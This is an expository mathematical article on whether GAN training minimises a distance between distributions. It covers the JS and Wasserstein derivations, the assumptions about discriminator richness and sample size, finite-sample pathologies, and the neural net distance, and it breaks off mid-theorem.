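# Do GANs minimise a distance between distributions? The assumptions about discriminator richness and sample size

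## How GAN training came to be read as minimising a distance

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that trains on real examples of some kind of data, such as photographs of faces, to produce new examples. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into a sample. The discriminator takes a real or generated sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means the sample is probably real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better separate real samples from generated ones and updating the generator so that its samples score higher. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method, and within three years it had become one of the dominant ways to fit a generative model to complicated data.

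Researchers usually explain GANs in terms of distance. The real examples come from one probability distribution and the generator's outputs follow another. On this account, the best score the discriminator can achieve measures how far apart the two distributions are, so a generator update that lowers this score brings the generated distribution closer to the real one. The original GAN then minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and a popular successor, the Wasserstein GAN, minimises the Wasserstein distance. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this account relies on a very rich class of discriminators and a very large number of samples, and that GANs in practice have neither.

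### The 2014 objective

Let $z$ be a vector of random noise, usually Gaussian or uniform, and let $G(z)$ be the generator's output. The distribution of these outputs is the generated distribution, $P_G$. When the generator is a deep network, nobody can write down a formula for $P_G$, but drawing a sample from it takes only one pass through the network. The true distribution of the data, $P_{\text{real}}$, which statisticians call the population distribution, is known only through examples.

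Goodfellow and colleagues tied the two networks together through one number, $V$:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and log is the natural logarithm. The inner maximum is the largest value of $V$ that any discriminator reaches against a given generator, and the goal is to find the generator for which this maximum is smallest.

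Neither term of $V$ can exceed 0. A discriminator that outputs 1 on all real data and 0 on all generated data scores 0. One that always outputs ½, which amounts to guessing, scores 2 log ½ = −log 4, about −1.386. Goodfellow explains in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that $V$ is the standard loss for training a two-way classifier, up to sign and a factor of two. Training the discriminator is therefore ordinary supervised learning with "real" and "generated" as the labels.

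The 2014 algorithm only approximates this objective. It draws small batches of real examples and noise vectors, then takes a small gradient step on the discriminator's parameters to increase $V$ on those batches. After $k$ such steps, each with new batches, it takes a small gradient step on the generator's parameters to decrease $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$.

### The best discriminator and its score

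Now hold the generator fixed and look for the best discriminator among all functions from data to [0, 1], whether or not any network could compute them. If $P_{\text{real}}(x)$ and $P_G(x)$ denote the probability densities at $x$, the two averages become one integral:

$$V(D,G) = \int \big[P_{\text{real}}(x)\log D(x) + P_G(x)\log(1-D(x))\big]\,dx$$

Since $D$ may be any function, its value at one point places no restriction on its value at another. The integral is therefore largest when the bracket is largest at every $x$ separately. That leaves a small calculus problem: for non-negative numbers $a$ and $b$, not both zero, find the $y$ that maximises $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$. The derivative $a/y - b/(1-y)$ vanishes at $y = a/(a+b)$, and because the function is concave this is the maximum. Hence

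$$D^*(x) = \frac{P_{\text{real}}(x)}{P_{\text{real}}(x)+P_G(x)}$$

If a fair coin decided whether to show a real or a generated sample, $D^*(x)$ would be the probability that $x$ is real.

The next step puts $D^*$ back into $V$. Write $M$ for the even mixture $(P_{\text{real}}+P_G)/2$, so that the denominator of $D^*$ is $2M$. Pulling out the two factors of 2 gives

$$\max_D V(D,G) = \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{real}}\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(P_G\,\|\,M) - 2\log 2$$

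The symbol KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \int P \log (P/Q)$, which is the average log ratio of the two densities under $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, is by definition the mean of the two KL terms above, so

$$\max_D V(D,G) = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(P_{\text{real}},P_G) - 2\log 2$$

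The JS divergence ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to log 2, for distributions that do not overlap. The inner maximum therefore ranges from −log 4, when the discriminator can only guess, to 0, when it separates the distributions perfectly.

Suppose, to put numbers on this, that the data consist of only two images, A and B. Real data are A 80% of the time, while the generator outputs A 40% of the time. Then $D^*(A) = 0.8/(0.8+0.4) = 2/3$ and $D^*(B) = 0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 1/4$. The score is

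$$0.8\log\tfrac23 + 0.2\log\tfrac14 + 0.4\log\tfrac13 + 0.6\log\tfrac34 \approx -1.214$$

Calculating the JS divergence directly gives the same score. The mixture $M$ gives A a probability of 0.6, and the two KL terms are 0.0915 and 0.0811. Their mean is JS = 0.0863, so the score is 2 × 0.0863 − 1.3863 = −1.2137. If the generator's share of A rises from 40% to 80%, $D^*$ becomes ½ on both images and the score falls to −1.386, its lowest possible value. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in general, the inner maximum is lowest exactly when $P_G = P_{\text{real}}$.

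Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) showed in *f-GAN* that the same two-network arrangement can target any f-divergence, which is a measure of the form $\int P_G\, f(P_{\text{real}}/P_G)$ where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. KL and JS are both f-divergences. Since then, choosing a GAN loss has looked much like choosing a divergence. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026), for example, starts its account of this type of GAN from a "variational representation" of a divergence, meaning the divergence rewritten as a maximum over discriminators.

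### The Wasserstein version

JS is a poor training signal for distributions that do not overlap, because it equals log 2 however close together they lie. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel vertical line segments in the plane, one at horizontal position 0 and the other at position θ, with probability spread evenly along each. JS is 0 when θ is 0 and log 2 for every other θ, so its gradient is zero whenever the segments are apart, and gradient descent cannot move θ towards 0.

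Their alternative, the Wasserstein distance, is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|$$

The infimum is over all transport plans γ, which are joint distributions with marginals $P$ and $Q$. A plan specifies how much mass moves from each $x$ to each $y$. For the two line segments, the distance is |θ|.

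Searching over transport plans is intractable for images. A theorem known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality replaces the search with a maximum over functions:

$$W(P,Q) = \sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f(x)]$$

A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance between its inputs, so $|f(x)-f(y)| \le \|x-y\|$. Half of the theorem has a one-line proof. For any plan γ and any 1-Lipschitz $f$, the gap between the two averages of $f$ equals $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[f(x)-f(y)]$, which is at most $\mathbb{E}_\gamma\|x-y\|$, so no function's gap exceeds the average distance under any plan. The harder half is proving that the largest gap equals the smallest average distance over all plans.

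If images A and B of the earlier example are a distance of 1 apart, the generator's excess probability of 0.4 on B has to travel a distance of 1, so $W = 0.4$. The dual form gives the same value, because the function with $f(A)=1$ and $f(B)=0$ is 1-Lipschitz and its expected values under the data and the generator differ by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the images are 3 apart instead, $W$ rises to 1.2 while JS stays at 0.0863, because JS does not depend on the distance between outcomes.

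In a Wasserstein GAN the discriminator is usually called a critic, because it outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The critic is trained to widen the gap in average score between real and generated samples, and the generator is trained to narrow it. Arjovsky and colleagues proved, under mild regularity conditions, that if $f$ is the 1-Lipschitz function that maximises this gap for the current generator, the gradient of the Wasserstein distance $W$ with respect to the generator's parameters $\theta$ is $-\mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_\theta f(G_\theta(z))]$. Backpropagation through the critic computes this gradient, so with such a critic the generator's update is a gradient descent step on the Wasserstein distance.

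### One definition for both

The class of functions in the maximum need not be either of the two that appear above. For any class $\mathcal{F}$, the largest gap in average value that a member of the class can show between two distributions is an integral probability metric:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}_{P}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\big|$$

The class of all 1-Lipschitz functions gives the Wasserstein distance. The class of all functions with values in [0, 1] gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event. For the two images, this is 0.4 at any separation. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) describes the class as specifying the resolution of the comparison.

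The logarithms keep JS out of this family, so Arora and colleagues used a wider definition. It needs a class $\mathcal{F}$ of discriminators with values in [0, 1], which contains $1-D$ whenever it contains $D$, and a concave function φ, the measuring function:

$$d_{\mathcal{F},\phi}(P,Q) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\phi(D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\phi(1-D(x))] - 2\phi(\tfrac12)$$

Subtracting $2\phi(\tfrac12)$ at the end makes the distance 0 when $P = Q$. In that case, because $\phi$ is concave, $\phi(D)+\phi(1-D)$ never exceeds $2\phi(\tfrac12)$, so the best a discriminator can do is output ½ everywhere.

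With φ(t) = t the constants cancel and an integral probability metric remains. With φ = log and $\mathcal{F}$ containing all functions, the two averages are $V$ itself. Their maximum is 2·JS − 2 log 2, the normalisation adds 2 log 2 back, and the result is 2·JS. Arora and colleagues call this case "the same as JS divergence", which drops the factor of two. Doubling a quantity does not move its minimum, so nothing about minimisation depends on the slip, but the ceiling is 2 log 2 and any error bound for $d_{\mathcal{F},\phi}$ is half as large when restated for JS. (Readers who compare papers will meet the same factor elsewhere: Arjovsky and colleagues define JS as the sum of the two KL terms, not their mean.)

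Their Wasserstein case needs a similar adjustment. The discriminators take values in [0, 1], so no gap can exceed 1, and the definition matches the true Wasserstein distance only when no two data points are more than 1 apart. For the images that are 3 apart, it gives 0.4, while the true distance is 1.2.

If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of discriminator networks with one fixed architecture and size, the same formula gives what Arora and colleagues named the neural net distance. Whether it is actually a distance depends on $\mathcal{F}$. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (2026) uses a similar general template to cover divergences, integral probability metrics and transport costs, and cautions that some of the resulting discrepancies can be zero for two distributions that differ.

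### The premises

Set out as an argument, the distance reading has three premises:

1. The discriminator ranges over a very rich class: all functions into [0, 1] for JS, all 1-Lipschitz functions for the Wasserstein distance.
2. The averages in the objective are averages over the population distribution and the generated distribution, or over samples so large that the difference does not matter.
3. The discriminator reaches the inner maximum before each generator update.

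The conclusion is that each generator update is a step down a distance between the generated distribution and the real one.

This claim is only about direction. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that $P_G$ converges to $P_{\text{real}}$, but only for updates that change $P_G$ directly. Goodfellow concedes in his tutorial that the proof does not carry over to updates of a network's parameters. The conclusion also assumes that the generator descends $V$ itself. Implementations often train it to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended because it gives stronger gradients early in training. The formula for the inner maximum still holds, as Zhao notes, but the generator no longer descends it.

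Arora and colleagues stated the assumptions about discriminator richness and sample size, and added, "Neither assumption holds in practice." This has since become a common caveat. For example, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, lists first among the limitations of GANs that finite models and samples invalidate the ideal analysis.

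The premise of an optimal discriminator attracts less notice. Arora and colleagues mention it when they describe the standard interpretation but leave it off their list of crucial assumptions, and writers who quote the distance reading in a sentence often omit it. Goodfellow and colleagues, however, made it an explicit condition of their original convergence proof, and Gulrajani and colleagues attached it to the Wasserstein claim in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). In practice, the algorithms do not train the discriminator to optimality. The 2014 algorithm ran one discriminator step per generator step because, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained, full optimisation would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. The overfitting concern is the sample-size problem that Arora and colleagues raised three years later.

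Each premise supports a different line of the derivation.

The point-by-point maximisation fails without a rich class of discriminators. A network with a fixed number of parameters cannot set its output at one image independently of its output at all the others, so the maximum of the integral can fall short of the integral of the maxima. The derivation by Nowozin and colleagues therefore has an inequality at this step. The best score within a restricted class is only a lower bound on the divergence, and a generator that lowers this bound has not necessarily lowered the divergence. Suppose that in the two-image example the discriminator's outputs have to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. The best choice is then $D(A)=0.6$ and $D(B)=0.4$, which gives a score of −1.265 and a JS estimate of 0.061, where the true value is 0.086. If the class contains only constants, the best score is −1.386 for every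 generator, so every pair of distributions appears identical.

How loose the bound is depends on the problem. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, using a discriminator with two hidden layers of 64 units each. For JS, the trained objective ended at 0.1226, against 0.1280 for the best possible fit, which they found by numerical integration. One dimension is an easy case, and it is much harder to determine what a network of limited size misses in thousands of dimensions. The Wasserstein derivation has the same weakness in its supremum. Arjovsky and colleagues kept their critic Lipschitz by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, which excludes some functions with a given Lipschitz constant. They called it "a pretty strong assumption" that the maximiser lies within the network family.

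Without population averages, the derivation fails one line earlier, where it rewrites averages as integrals over densities. A training set of $m$ examples supplies only the empirical distribution, which puts probability $1/m$ on each example. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (Sinn and Rawat, 2017) shows that counts then replace densities in $D^*$, so the optimal output at $x$ is the number of times $x$ occurs among the real examples, divided by the number of times it occurs in the real and generated samples together. When the data are continuous, no point occurs twice. The best discriminator then outputs 1 on every training example and 0 on every generated one, and can output anything elsewhere. Its score is 0 for practically any generator.

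Finite sampling distorts the two-image example less, because its outcomes repeat. Five real draws with three As and five generated draws with two As would give a JS of 0.020 instead of 0.086, and more draws would correct the estimate. For continuous data, no finite number of draws corrects it. This also explains why, according to the survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), the cost of a well-trained discriminator approaches 0 in practice and not 2·JS − 2 log 2. The two values are equal when JS is log 2, which is exactly the divergence between two finite samples that share no point.

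Without an optimal discriminator, the substitution of $D^*$ fails, and the generator's gradient is no longer the gradient of the inner maximum. The two gradients agree at the maximiser because $V$ is flat in $D$ there, so a small change in the generator moves the inner maximum by exactly as much as it moves $V$ with $D$ held fixed. In the two-image example, suppose the discriminator is frozen at 2/3 on A and 1/4 on B, which is optimal when the generator outputs A 40% of the time. Let $q$ be the generator's probability of A. The only part of $V$ that depends on the generator is now $q\log\tfrac13 + (1-q)\log\tfrac34$, which falls steadily as $q$ grows. The first small step from 0.4 does reduce the JS divergence, but continued descent against the frozen discriminator carries $q$ past the correct value of 0.8 and on to 1, where the generator outputs only A. Descent settles at 0.8 only if the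 discriminator keeps returning to its optimum.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that in the original GAN, when the two distributions barely overlap, the generator's gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches its optimum. The Wasserstein distance still provides a useful gradient in that case, so Arjovsky and colleagues advised training the critic to optimality. But their default was five critic steps per generator step, on batches of 64 samples.

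## Sample size: why the ideal distances cannot be read off the data

Even if the discriminator can be any function into [0, 1], or any 1-Lipschitz function, and reaches the inner maximum before every generator update, the sample is still finite. The objective then gives an exact JS divergence or Wasserstein distance, but between two empirical distributions, $\hat P_{\text{real}}$ for the training examples and $\hat P_G$ for a set of generated ones. This is useful only if the distance between the samples stays close to the distance between the distributions they were drawn from.

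Arora and colleagues turned that condition into a definition. A generated distribution generalises under a distance, with error ε, if with high probability

$$\big|\operatorname{dist}(P_{\text{real}},P_G) - \operatorname{dist}(\hat P_{\text{real}},\hat P_G)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

This notion of generalisation comes from classification, where it means that a classifier's error on the training examples is close to its error on new ones. The generator must produce its examples after its parameters are final. The number of these examples may grow no faster than a fixed power of the data dimension $d$, because training has to finish in a reasonable time. A generator can generalise in this sense and still be bad, as long as its distance from the real distribution is equally large on the samples and in the population.

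### Two samples from one Gaussian

The easiest case is a perfect generator. Suppose $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_G$ are both the Gaussian $\mu = N(0, I/d)$, whose $d$ coordinates are independent with variance $1/d$. Every distance between the two distributions is then 0. Suppose we draw $m$ real and $m$ generated points.

The JS divergence between the two sets is log 2, its largest possible value, because samples of continuous data have no points in common. This holds for every $m$ and every $d$, including $d = 1$.

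The Wasserstein distance takes geometry into account, so the argument needs a few more steps. The difference between a real point $x$ and a generated point $y$ is itself Gaussian, with variance $2/d$ in each coordinate. Its squared length therefore averages 2, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8/d}$. For $d = 1{,}000$ that is 0.09, so a typical pair lies about 1.41 apart, give or take 0.03. A standard tail bound limits how often a pair comes much closer:

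$$\Pr\big[\|x-y\|^2 \le 2t\big] \le \exp\!\big(-\tfrac d2\,(t-1-\ln t)\big) \quad \text{for } t<1$$

A distance of 1.1 corresponds to $t = 0.605$, and for $d = 1{,}000$ the bound is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. With $m = 50{,}000$ there are 2.5 billion pairs of real and generated points, so the chance that any pair is closer than 1.1 is at most about 10⁻¹⁴. The closest pair will probably be about 1.22 apart. Every transport plan moves all of the mass from real points to generated points, so the Wasserstein distance between the samples is almost certainly at least 1.1, although the true distance is 0. It is also at most about 1.41, because spreading each real point's mass evenly over the generated points moves it about 1.41 on average.

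Arora and colleagues proved this for general $d$ and $m$, with a failure probability of at most $m^2 e^{-cd}$ for some constant $c$. (The printed proof infers a distance of 1.1 from a smallest gap of 1, which does not follow, but the preceding inequality gives a smallest gap of $\sqrt{1.9}$, about 1.38, in high enough dimension, which is sufficient.) The bound stops applying only if the sample size grows exponentially with the dimension. At $d = 1{,}000$, even with a hundred billion points on each side, the distance is above 1.1 with 95% probability.

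Their Lemma 1 compares a sample with the population. For the same $d$ and $m$, the chance that a new draw from $\mu$ lies within 1.2 of any of the $m$ sample points is below two in a million, so practically all of the population's mass has to travel at least 1.2 to reach the sample. Even with unlimited generated points, a perfect generator is therefore at least about 1.2 from its own training set. The lemma requires the sample points to come from $\mu$. The published proof allows arbitrary fixed points, but the result fails if they all lie at the origin, because draws from $\mu$ have a length of about 1 and so they are within 1.2 of it.

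### Why a little noise does not help

Blurring is a natural remedy for the JS divergence. Gaussian noise spreads each point into a small cloud, so the two distributions overlap and the divergence can take values other than log 2. Sinn and Rawat showed that the blurred distributions are equal only when the originals are, so blurring doesn't change the goal at the population level.

Arora and colleagues added noise from $N(0, \sigma^2 I/d)$, which has a typical length of σ, to both empirical distributions. They proved that the JS divergence stays above $\log 2 - 1/m$ with high probability as long as σ is below a small constant divided by $\sqrt{\log m}$. Each noisy point stays so close to its original sample that the best discriminator only has to find the nearest sample and check whether it is real or generated.

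The condition on σ is sufficient, but in high dimension it is far from necessary. Let $d = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, so that the noise is as large as the data. A noisy point then lies about 1 from its own sample and about $\sqrt 3$ from any other. The noise density at distance $r$ from a sample is proportional to $e^{-dr^2/2\sigma^2}$, so another sample typically contributes less density at that point than the point's own sample does, by a factor of about $e^{-1000}$. Even the combined contribution of 50,000 other samples is negligible.

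Wide enough noise prevents the vanishing gradient that a perfect discriminator causes. However, Sinn and Rawat proved that with this noise, the optimum of the sample objective is still a generator that reproduces the training examples.

### Generators that do better on the sample than a perfect one

The derivation of the JS formula also holds when the empirical distribution $\hat P_{\text{real}}$ replaces $P_{\text{real}}$. With an ideal discriminator and an unlimited supply of generated samples, the inner maximum is therefore $2\,\mathrm{JS}(\hat P_{\text{real}}, P_G) - 2\log 2$, which is lowest exactly when $P_G = \hat P_{\text{real}}$. The Wasserstein objective has the same minimiser. The best possible generator under either ideal objective memorises the training set and outputs its examples at random.

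For the Gaussian with $d = 1{,}000$, the next table gives the Wasserstein distance from the population for three generators, and their distance on a sample of 50,000 real and 50,000 generated points.

| Generator | Distance from the population | Distance on the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: draws from μ | 0 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Constant: always outputs the zero vector | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Memorising: replays the training set | at least 1.2 | about 0.5 |

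Ranking the generators by their sample scores gives exactly the wrong order. The constant generator scores 1.0 because every real point is at a distance of about 1 from the origin, which is closer than two random points are to each other. The memorising generator scores 0.5 instead of 0 only because 50,000 random draws from 50,000 stored points miss about 37% of them, so that share of the mass has to move. With five million draws, its score falls below 0.06 and the JS divergence on the samples falls to about 0.001, while the true JS divergence is still log 2.

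Sinn and Rawat added that memorisation is the only optimum when training draws fresh noise vectors. If training instead reuses one fixed set, the optimal generator has to map those vectors onto the training examples, but its outputs on all other noise are arbitrary.

A similar inversion occurs with real data. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) computed exact Wasserstein distances between batches from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. A batch of copies of the average face was 47.91 from real batches on average, and a batch of cluster centres, which look like blurred faces, was 39.44 away. Batches of real faces were further from one another than from either of these. With standard Gaussian data, copies of the mean were closer to a real batch than a second real batch was once the dimension exceeded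 about 15.

### The rate, and which dimension counts

Dudley found in 1968 that, for a distribution with a density on a bounded region of $d$-dimensional space with $d > 2$, the expected Wasserstein distance between the distribution and a sample of $m$ points shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance takes $2^d$ times as many samples, or about a million times as many for $d = 20$.

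*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) gives a short version of Dudley's argument for the lower bound, which works by counting balls. Suppose that covering a fraction $1-\tau$ of the probability with balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ takes at least $\varepsilon^{-d}$ of them. Choose $\varepsilon = \tfrac12 m^{-1/d}$, so that $\varepsilon^{-d}$ exceeds $m$. Then $m$ balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ centred on the $m$ points cannot cover that fraction, so with probability at least $\tau$ a new draw lies $\varepsilon/2$ or more from every point. The distance is therefore at least $\tfrac{\tau}{4} m^{-1/d}$. The proof does not require the points to be random, so the bound holds even for the best-placed $m$ points, and random points match those up to a constant factor.

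The proof of the upper bound considers one scale $k$ at a time, dividing the space into about $3^{kd}$ cells of width $3^{-k}$. Sampling error puts about $\sqrt{3^{kd}/m}$ of the probability in the wrong cells, and correcting it means moving that mass about $3^{-k}$. When $d > 2$, the product of these two quantities grows as the cells get finer, so the finest useful scale dominates. That scale has about as many cells as samples, and each cell is about $m^{-1/d}$ wide.

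Covering numbers also show why $d$ should be the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the number of pixels. If the data lie on a smooth 20-dimensional surface inside a space of 3,000 pixel values, the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover them grows like $\varepsilon^{-20}$, and Weed and Bach proved that the rate follows this intrinsic dimension. The distance can fall faster at small sample sizes. If the data fall into $k$ clusters of radius $\Delta$, in a space scaled to have diameter at most 1, the expected distance is at most $12\sqrt{k/m}$ until $m$ reaches $k/(4\Delta^2)$. For ten clusters of radius 0.01, this bound holds up to 25,000 samples, where it equals 0.24. Beyond that, further improvement depends on how well the samples cover the inside of each cluster, so the slow rate takes over.

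Weed and Bach assumed a bounded space, which excludes Gaussians. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) gives finite-sample bounds for distributions on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. Estimators that exploit a smooth density can improve on the raw sample, as a later section describes. Heavy blurring also helps. For Gaussian noise whose size stays fixed as the sample grows, the lower bound in *Mean convergence rates for Gaussian-smoothed Wasserstein distances and classical Wasserstein distances* (2025) is of order $m^{-1/2-\varepsilon}$, and the exponent does not depend on the dimension. But that distance compares blurred distributions, and the constants in such bounds can still grow quickly with the dimension.

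Stanczuk and colleagues measured this slow rate in 20 dimensions, because earlier work had estimated the intrinsic dimension of CelebA and of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, at around 20. They drew pairs of samples of 10 to 10,000 points from the standard Gaussian $N(0, I)$ and averaged the exact Wasserstein distance over many pairs. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was still far from 0 at 10,000 points. On logarithmic axes the averages fell close to a straight line, as a power law predicts. They extended the line and concluded that an error of 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples and an error of 0.01 more than 10⁴⁰.

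The two figures are sixteen and thirty-six orders of magnitude beyond the largest simulated sample, so their exact exponents are unreliable. An error of 0.1 is also a strict target, since a draw from this Gaussian has a length of about 4.5 and 0.1 is about 2% of that. Still, the factor of 10²⁰ between the two figures is what the rate $m^{-1/20}$ implies for a tenfold gain in accuracy, and no dataset is close to either size.

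The hard part is finding the critic. If we already knew the best 1-Lipschitz function for the two populations, we could estimate the gap between its average scores by averaging over samples, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. But in training, we have to find that function from the same samples.

### Gradients that point to the wrong place

Training a generator depends more on the slope of the distance than on its value, and sampling error changes the slope because the error varies with the generator's parameters. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) shows this with data that take only the values 0 and 1.

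Let the data equal 1 with probability $\theta^*$, and let the generator output 1 with probability θ. As with the two images one unit apart, $W = |\theta - \theta^*|$. A sample of $m$ real values, of which a share $\hat\theta$ are ones, gives the estimate $|\theta - \hat\theta|$. Its gradient is +1 when θ is above $\hat\theta$ and −1 when θ is below, whatever the size of the gap. Averaged over samples, the gradient is

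$$2\Pr[\hat\theta < \theta] - 1$$

Gradient descent on fresh samples therefore settles where $\hat\theta$ is as likely to fall below θ as above it. That point is the median of $\hat\theta$, whereas $\theta^*$ is its mean.

With $m = 1$ and $\theta^* = 0.6$, the average gradient is −0.2 at every θ, so gradient descent pushes the generator to $\theta = 1$, where it outputs only ones. With $m = 6$ and the same $\theta^*$, descent ends at 2/3 instead of 0.6. With $m = 5$ and $\theta^* = 0.9$, all five samples are ones 59% of the time, so descent again ends at $\theta = 1$, and the generator never outputs the zeros it should produce 10% of the time.

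Bellemare and colleagues proved that for every $m$ there is a pair of such distributions for which the average gradient is wrong by at least $2e^{-2}$, about 0.27. But in their construction the bad values of θ fill an interval of width only $1/m$ next to $\theta^*$, and under mild conditions the sample gradient for any fixed pair of distributions converges to the true one as $m$ grows. In this example a batch of 64 would misplace the minimum by at most about a percentage point. The displacement can be much larger in high dimension, as the table of Gaussian generators shows, and there the minimum on the sample is a different kind of generator.

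"The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients" proposes the Cramér distance as an alternative to the Wasserstein distance. For 0/1 data, where the true probability of a 1 is $\theta^*$ and the model's is $\theta$, the Cramér distance is $(\theta-\theta^*)^2$. The gradient of its sample version is $2(\theta-\hat\theta)$, where $\hat\theta$ is the fraction of 1s in the sample. Averaged over samples, this is exactly the true gradient, $2(\theta-\theta^*)$.

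A Wasserstein GAN never computes $W$ directly, but bias still enters when the critic is learned. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), a study of GANs with a different type of critic, explains how. For a fixed critic, the gradient on a new batch is an unbiased estimate of that critic's gradient over the full distributions. But the critic was trained on a sample, and the best critic for a sample is not the best for the population. Its score on that sample is also too high on average, because the best population critic is among the candidates, and the maximum over all candidates is at least as high as that critic's score.

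### Three different sample sizes

Discussions of "the sample size" of a GAN often mix up the training set, the mini-batch and the supply of generated samples.

A GAN can learn about the population only from its training set, which for CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 images. Lemma 1 and the $m^{-1/d}$ rate apply directly to this set. Training for longer or generating more samples does not bring the training set any closer to the population.

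The mini-batch is the set of examples used in one gradient step, often 64. In ordinary GAN training the critic keeps its parameters from one batch to the next, so over thousands of steps it learns from the whole training set, and a small batch mainly makes each step noisier. But if an algorithm computes the exact Wasserstein distance for every batch, the critic is optimal only for comparing those 64 images with 64 others, and the batch size replaces $m$ in every result above. Stanczuk and colleagues call this the batch Wasserstein distance, to distinguish it from the distance between the distributions. Larger batches reduce the error only slightly. At an intrinsic dimension of 20, going from 64 images to all 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set would cut it by a factor of about 1.4.

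Generating samples takes only computation, so the generator can produce as many as training needs. A large number of generated samples closes the gap between $\hat P_G$ and $P_G$, but does not affect the gap between $\hat P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{real}}$. In the Gaussian example, adding generated samples even lowers the measured distance for the memorising generator, while the distance for the perfect generator stays above 1.2.

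None of this contradicts the good results that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for Wasserstein GANs. Arora and colleagues pointed out that a critic network of limited size computes a weaker distance than the Wasserstein distance, and that this weaker distance can be estimated from a sample of realistic size.

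## Discriminator size: what a network of limited capacity can detect

The weaker distance that a critic of limited size computes is the neural net distance. Fix an architecture with $p$ trainable parameters, and let $D_v$ be the network whose parameters are the entries of the vector $v$. The discriminator class contains the networks $D_v$ for every $v$ in an allowed set $\mathcal{V}$, and the general distance of Arora and colleagues becomes

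$$d_{NN}(P,Q) = \sup_{v\in\mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\phi(D_v(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\phi(1-D_v(x))] - 2\phi(\tfrac12)$$

With φ(t) = t, this distance is the largest gap in average output that any network in the class can show between $P$ and $Q$. If a discriminator labels each sample "real" with probability $D(x)$, and half the samples are real, its accuracy is one half plus half its gap. At a distance of 0.1, no network in the class is right more than 55% of the time.

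### A linear critic on the Gaussian samples

The simplest critic is a single linear layer, $f_w(x) = w\cdot x$, with the length of $w$ at most 1. With the best choice of $w$, its average outputs on two distributions differ by the distance between their means. Every such function is 1-Lipschitz, so these critics are a small subset of those that define the Wasserstein distance.

In the earlier example of two samples of 50,000 points each from the Gaussian $N(0, I/d)$ with $d = 1{,}000$, the Wasserstein distance between the samples is above 1.1, although the true distance is 0. The linear critic's distance, which is the distance between the sample means, is only about $\sqrt{2/50{,}000} \approx 0.006$. The linear critic's distance therefore generalises well at this sample size, while the Wasserstein distance does not.

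The linear critic, however, detects only differences in the mean. The perfect generator and the one that always outputs the zero vector are both at distance 0 from the Gaussian, and the one that replays its 50,000 training points is at a distance of about 0.004. The Wasserstein distance ranks these three generators wrongly on the samples, and the linear critic cannot separate them even with unlimited data.

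### The sample size a network needs

Larger networks can separate more pairs of distributions, but estimating their distance takes more samples. Theorem 3.1 of Arora and colleagues gives a sufficient number. It uses the following quantities:

- $p$ is the number of discriminator parameters. The parameter vectors lie in a ball of radius 1, which rescaling can always arrange.
- $L$ limits how fast the output changes with the parameters: $|D_v(x) - D_{v'}(x)| \le L\|v-v'\|$ for every input $x$.
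- $L_\phi$ limits in the same way how fast φ changes, and Δ limits its size, so that φ takes values between −Δ and Δ.
- $m$ is the number of samples from each of the two distributions, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem.

If

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$,

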